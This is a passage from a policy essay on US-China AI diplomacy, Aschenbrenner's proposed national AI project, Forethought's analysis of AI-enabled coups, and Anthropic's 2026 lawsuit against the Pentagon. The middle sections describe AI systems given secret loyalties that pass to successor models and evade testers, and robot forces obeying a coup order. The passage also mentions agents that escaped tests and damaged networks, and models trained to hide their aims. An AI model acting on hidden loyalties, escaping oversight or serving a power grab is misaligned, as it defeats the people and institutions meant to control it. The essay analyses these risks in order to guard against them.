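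Bessent called the September meeting a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The results came a few days later, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised faster work on military crisis communications but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

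The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he reported afterwards was an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

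Those promises differ because, under the weaker one, an officer could order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding still addresses a danger that Rendall and his colleagues describe, a war that machines start before anyone can stop them. Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

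Aschenbrenner expects China to bargain seriously only after it can see that America has won, but China agreed to talks in the autumn of 2026, when America was only a few months ahead. Their agreement looks more like a response to shared risk than to an American victory. If an American agent escaped from a test, as several had that summer, and damaged a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. Both governments would want a quick way to find out what had happened, and neither has to give up any AI capability to set one up.

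There is some evidence that American strength plays a role too. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to the understanding on military AI. That supports Anthropic's view that export controls and diplomacy can go together. But nothing suggests that the controls produced the agreement, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the controls to strain the improved relations.

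It is also unclear which side looked stronger at the summit. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese commentators, however, said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). If each side thinks the other entered talks out of weakness, a longer American lead may not have the effect on Beijing that realists expect.

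China may also have agreed for reasons that have little to do with AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Beijing treated the earlier talks under Biden largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the Americans saw them as a way to manage risk. In 2026 the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, and a friendly agreement on AI may have helped.

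All of these measures required little sacrifice, so they are a poor test of whether China would accept limits on its AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed international rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi risks little by taking this position as long as Trump refuses. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, support from the two leaders will create "a channel rather than a process". Realists and their critics would learn much more from an agreement that required both countries to give something up, such as a limit on training runs verified by inspectors. Neither government had proposed one by the end of November.

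## Who inside the United States would control the technology

If superintelligence let the United States dominate other countries, it would also let whoever controlled it dominate the rest of the country. The controller could be the president, the armed forces, a new agency or a company's chief executive. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge, while Amodei wants private companies to keep building AI under a regulator. In 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, went to court against the Pentagon over who decides how the armed forces use its AI.

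### The government project

*Situational Awareness* presents the government project mainly as a prediction. Aschenbrenner thinks that once officials understand superintelligence, they will not leave it to a start-up, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) by 2027 or 2028. They might form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government through defence contracts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

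Besides the danger of spies, he thinks commercial competition could push every laboratory to rush through the intelligence explosion. The laboratories would have to act together to give up part of a lead for safety, and he considers ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving the job to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best".

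Companies would still have a large role. Boeing built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects a similar civilian market for AI once the most dangerous period has passed. He notes that private contractors make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his project would involve private companies more than is usual for a weapon of this kind.

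Aschenbrenner's case for a military chain of command starts from the principle that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would be doing most of their work. He has little faith in company boards, and says the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He apparently means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He says the American armed forces could already seize power, but the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it.

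Aschenbrenner would add some checks by involving Congress and having the Senate confirm the project's key officials. By contrast, even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

The argument is weakest where it relies on generals. If AI can replace a chief executive's employees, it can also replace a president's soldiers, and Aschenbrenner himself expects robotic armies. The institutions he trusts have a record of more than two centuries, but throughout that time governments needed people to carry out their orders.

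### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this problem in detail and describes three ways in which advanced AI could free a leader from needing other people's cooperation:

- An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader.
- A developer could build AI systems with a secret loyalty that testers fail to find.
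- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

A president could use the first of these in the following way.

1. During a confrontation with a rival power, the armed forces buy AI-controlled robots to replace some of their soldiers, because they fear falling behind.
2. The president asks for robots that obey presidential orders. The request sounds reasonable, since the president is already commander-in-chief.
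3. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but do not settle which comes first if the two conflict. Commanders are reluctant to let a machine judge whether an order is legal, and with today's military AI that is the human operator's job.
4. The armed forces deploy the robots widely, though not everywhere. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening.
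5. The president orders the robots to seize power and gives them a legal justification that AI helped to write. They obey.

Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Nobody has to be planning a coup during the first four steps, since each has an ordinary military or political reason. This makes the scenario more believable than one that needs a conspiracy from the start. But it requires robots that can fully replace soldiers, which do not exist. It also requires Congress, the courts and the officers to allow the third step, although Forethought expects close scrutiny of any such system.

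A company's leader could gain control through AI models that are secretly loyal to them. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could tell it to build this loyalty into the next model. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor, and the armed forces might eventually buy a model that has it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Forethought calls these examples basic and easy to discover.

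Aschenbrenner's project would not remove this danger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government merges all frontier development into a single project, and its director secretly makes the army's drones and tanks loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

A ruler could also stop needing voters' support more gradually. Forethought describes a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first. These systems could expand surveillance and censorship and target opponents without needing the civil servants who might have objected or resigned.

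Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher if only one project builds frontier AI, and that government centralisation could give such a project a lead of many years. Realists want a lead like that over China, but the project would be equally far ahead of Congress, the courts and outside auditors, whose weaker AI might not be able to find a hidden loyalty in the project's AI. Merging teams, which Armstrong and his colleagues had suggested to reduce the pressure to cut corners, might therefore make an accident less likely but a coup more likely.

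### What the government has done so far

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this recommendation as a sign that the idea of a race had taken hold in Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on a year of research into how to set up and secure a national project, warns that doing so would not be easy.

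Washington has not started a Manhattan Project for AI. In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Anton Leicht doubted that the government would step in decisively when Aschenbrenner predicted, and thought the laboratories would adapt to such predictions. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the comparison with the atomic bomb and asks which difficult step America could stop China from repeating. The software that helps a model carry out tasks is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at the author's start-up built an effective version in a few months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but the government already restricts them without running a laboratory.

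The closest thing to a central authority is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. The Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Choosing an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that the security agencies would become involved. But the task force's main public work has been agreeing on deadlines for safety teams and auditors under the White House accord, and the companies still own the models and decide what to build.

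### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under an Anthropic usage policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

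*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, includes both sides' positions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the parallel case in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would blacklist the company or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. |
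| 27 February | Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, under different laws. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a first ruling for Anthropic. |
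| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during the case. |
| 27 August | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that the company could do neither, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Nor could it see whether the Pentagon was respecting the two restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in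 the press.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also cited the government's own conduct after the formal designation. Michael emailed Amodei the next day that they were "very close" to a contract, and in April agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The Pentagon also had a more reasonable concern. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of essential military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. Aschenbrenner objects to private command of superintelligence for much the same reason. Amodei is unelected, and having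 to call a company during a battle would be a real problem for the military.

But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier. Lin accepted its right to do so, and Hegseth had told Anthropic there were many others. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Blacklisting Anthropic went much further than switching suppliers. The threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with the claim that its product was dangerous.

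The Washington judges deferred more to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

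Because the two courts applied different laws, Anthropic won in California but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

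The dispute supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that officials would not let a company set the terms for military AI. It counts against his confidence in constitutional checks. A judge took six months to rule fully against what she found to be illegal retaliation, and another court then sided with the government on the related designation. The dispute also shows that one company's refusal achieves little when a competitor is willing to sign.

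### Amodei's safeguards

Congress could write limits on the use of AI into law instead of leaving them to contract negotiations. A contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would then exclude the uses Congress had banned, whichever company supplied the model. Amodei proposed several such laws in June 2026.

One proposed ban would stop the government from buying the data that Americans share with internet providers and other private companies and analysing it in bulk. AI makes such analysis much more revealing, because it can infer intimate details about millions of people. The ban might make it harder to catch some spies or terrorists, but it would not slow AI research or affect the American lead over China.

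Another proposal would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work, while allowing them against foreign armies. This would do little to weaken the United States in a competition with China. But a president attempting a coup is already breaking the law and might ignore the ban too, and robots built for a foreign war could be just as useful at home. The ban would therefore need to be backed by machines built to refuse illegal orders.

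Amodei would make autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. These safeguards would address the third step of Forethought's scenario. They could also slow military deployment, since engineers would have to test the weapons in legally ambiguous situations and protect the switch from an enemy trying to disarm the whole force. The laboratories could still continue their research at full speed.

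Finally, he proposes that anyone facing a lawsuit or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government is allowed to use in that case. Officials could comply by using a weaker model instead of releasing their best one. The rule would help citizens in court but would not help stop a coup.

Amodei also wants stronger checks on AI companies, citing the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Aschenbrenner's doubts about special governance structures apply to the trust too, at least until it has overruled the company's leaders on something important and prevailed.

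### Oversight, several suppliers and allies

Some safeguards against a coup would also help protect the US lead. Forethought wants laboratories to have security that applies even to their senior executives. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model would make it harder for a spy to steal the model and for a chief executive to give it a secret loyalty.

Other Forethought proposals conflict with the realists' plan. Forethought wants the armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, which would be hard to do if the laboratories fully merged. It also wants developers to share their best capabilities with several outside groups, which would give China more places to steal from. Forethought would accept a single project only if it were necessary to reduce other risks.

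Congressional oversight would take little time if a few members and technical staff had full access to the project. Formal notices are not enough. The law Hegseth used on 3 March required him to decide that no milder measure would work and to explain the designation to congressional committees, but Lin found that his letters did not describe any milder measure he had considered.

Courts can act faster than the six months Lin needed for her full decision. Her first ruling came within four weeks, but even that is a long time in an intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week. Judges also defer more to the government in wartime. The Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April partly because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses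 bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A close race with China could make judges just as deferential for years.

Aschenbrenner expects allies to provide checks too. The Quebec Agreement created such a check, since Britain and America each promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. It lasted only until 1948, when Britain gave up its right of consent, two years after Congress had cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Sharing control of AI would bring in more researchers and chips, which could lengthen the lead, but joint decisions take longer. Allies would have more leverage if they held working copies of the models, though each copy would be another target for theft. Japan and South Korea could refuse to supply parts for new chips, but that would not stop a system that was already running.
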